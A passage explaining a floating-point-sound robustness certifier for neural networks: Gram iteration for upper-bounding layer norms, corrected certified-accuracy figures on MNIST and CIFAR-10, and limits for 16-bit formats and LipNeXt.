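The certifier finds E₁ and E₂ by tracking the error through the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by slightly more than its operator norm and adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of its signals. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

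The computed layer norms must themselves be upper bounds, so Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, instead of power iteration. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the operator norm each time. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is never smaller than the operator norm, so taking its square root once for each replacement gives an upper bound on the original matrix's norm. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose norm is 2, the successive bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. Murray adds the calculation's rounding error to the result.

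The corrected check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It lowered certified accuracy only from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST, but from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network's hidden values with those from a more precise run gave smaller error bounds and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%.

The check certified nothing in a 16-bit format. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, an even less precise 16-bit format, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether LipNeXt's constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, so it cannot check the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet certificates in the tables.
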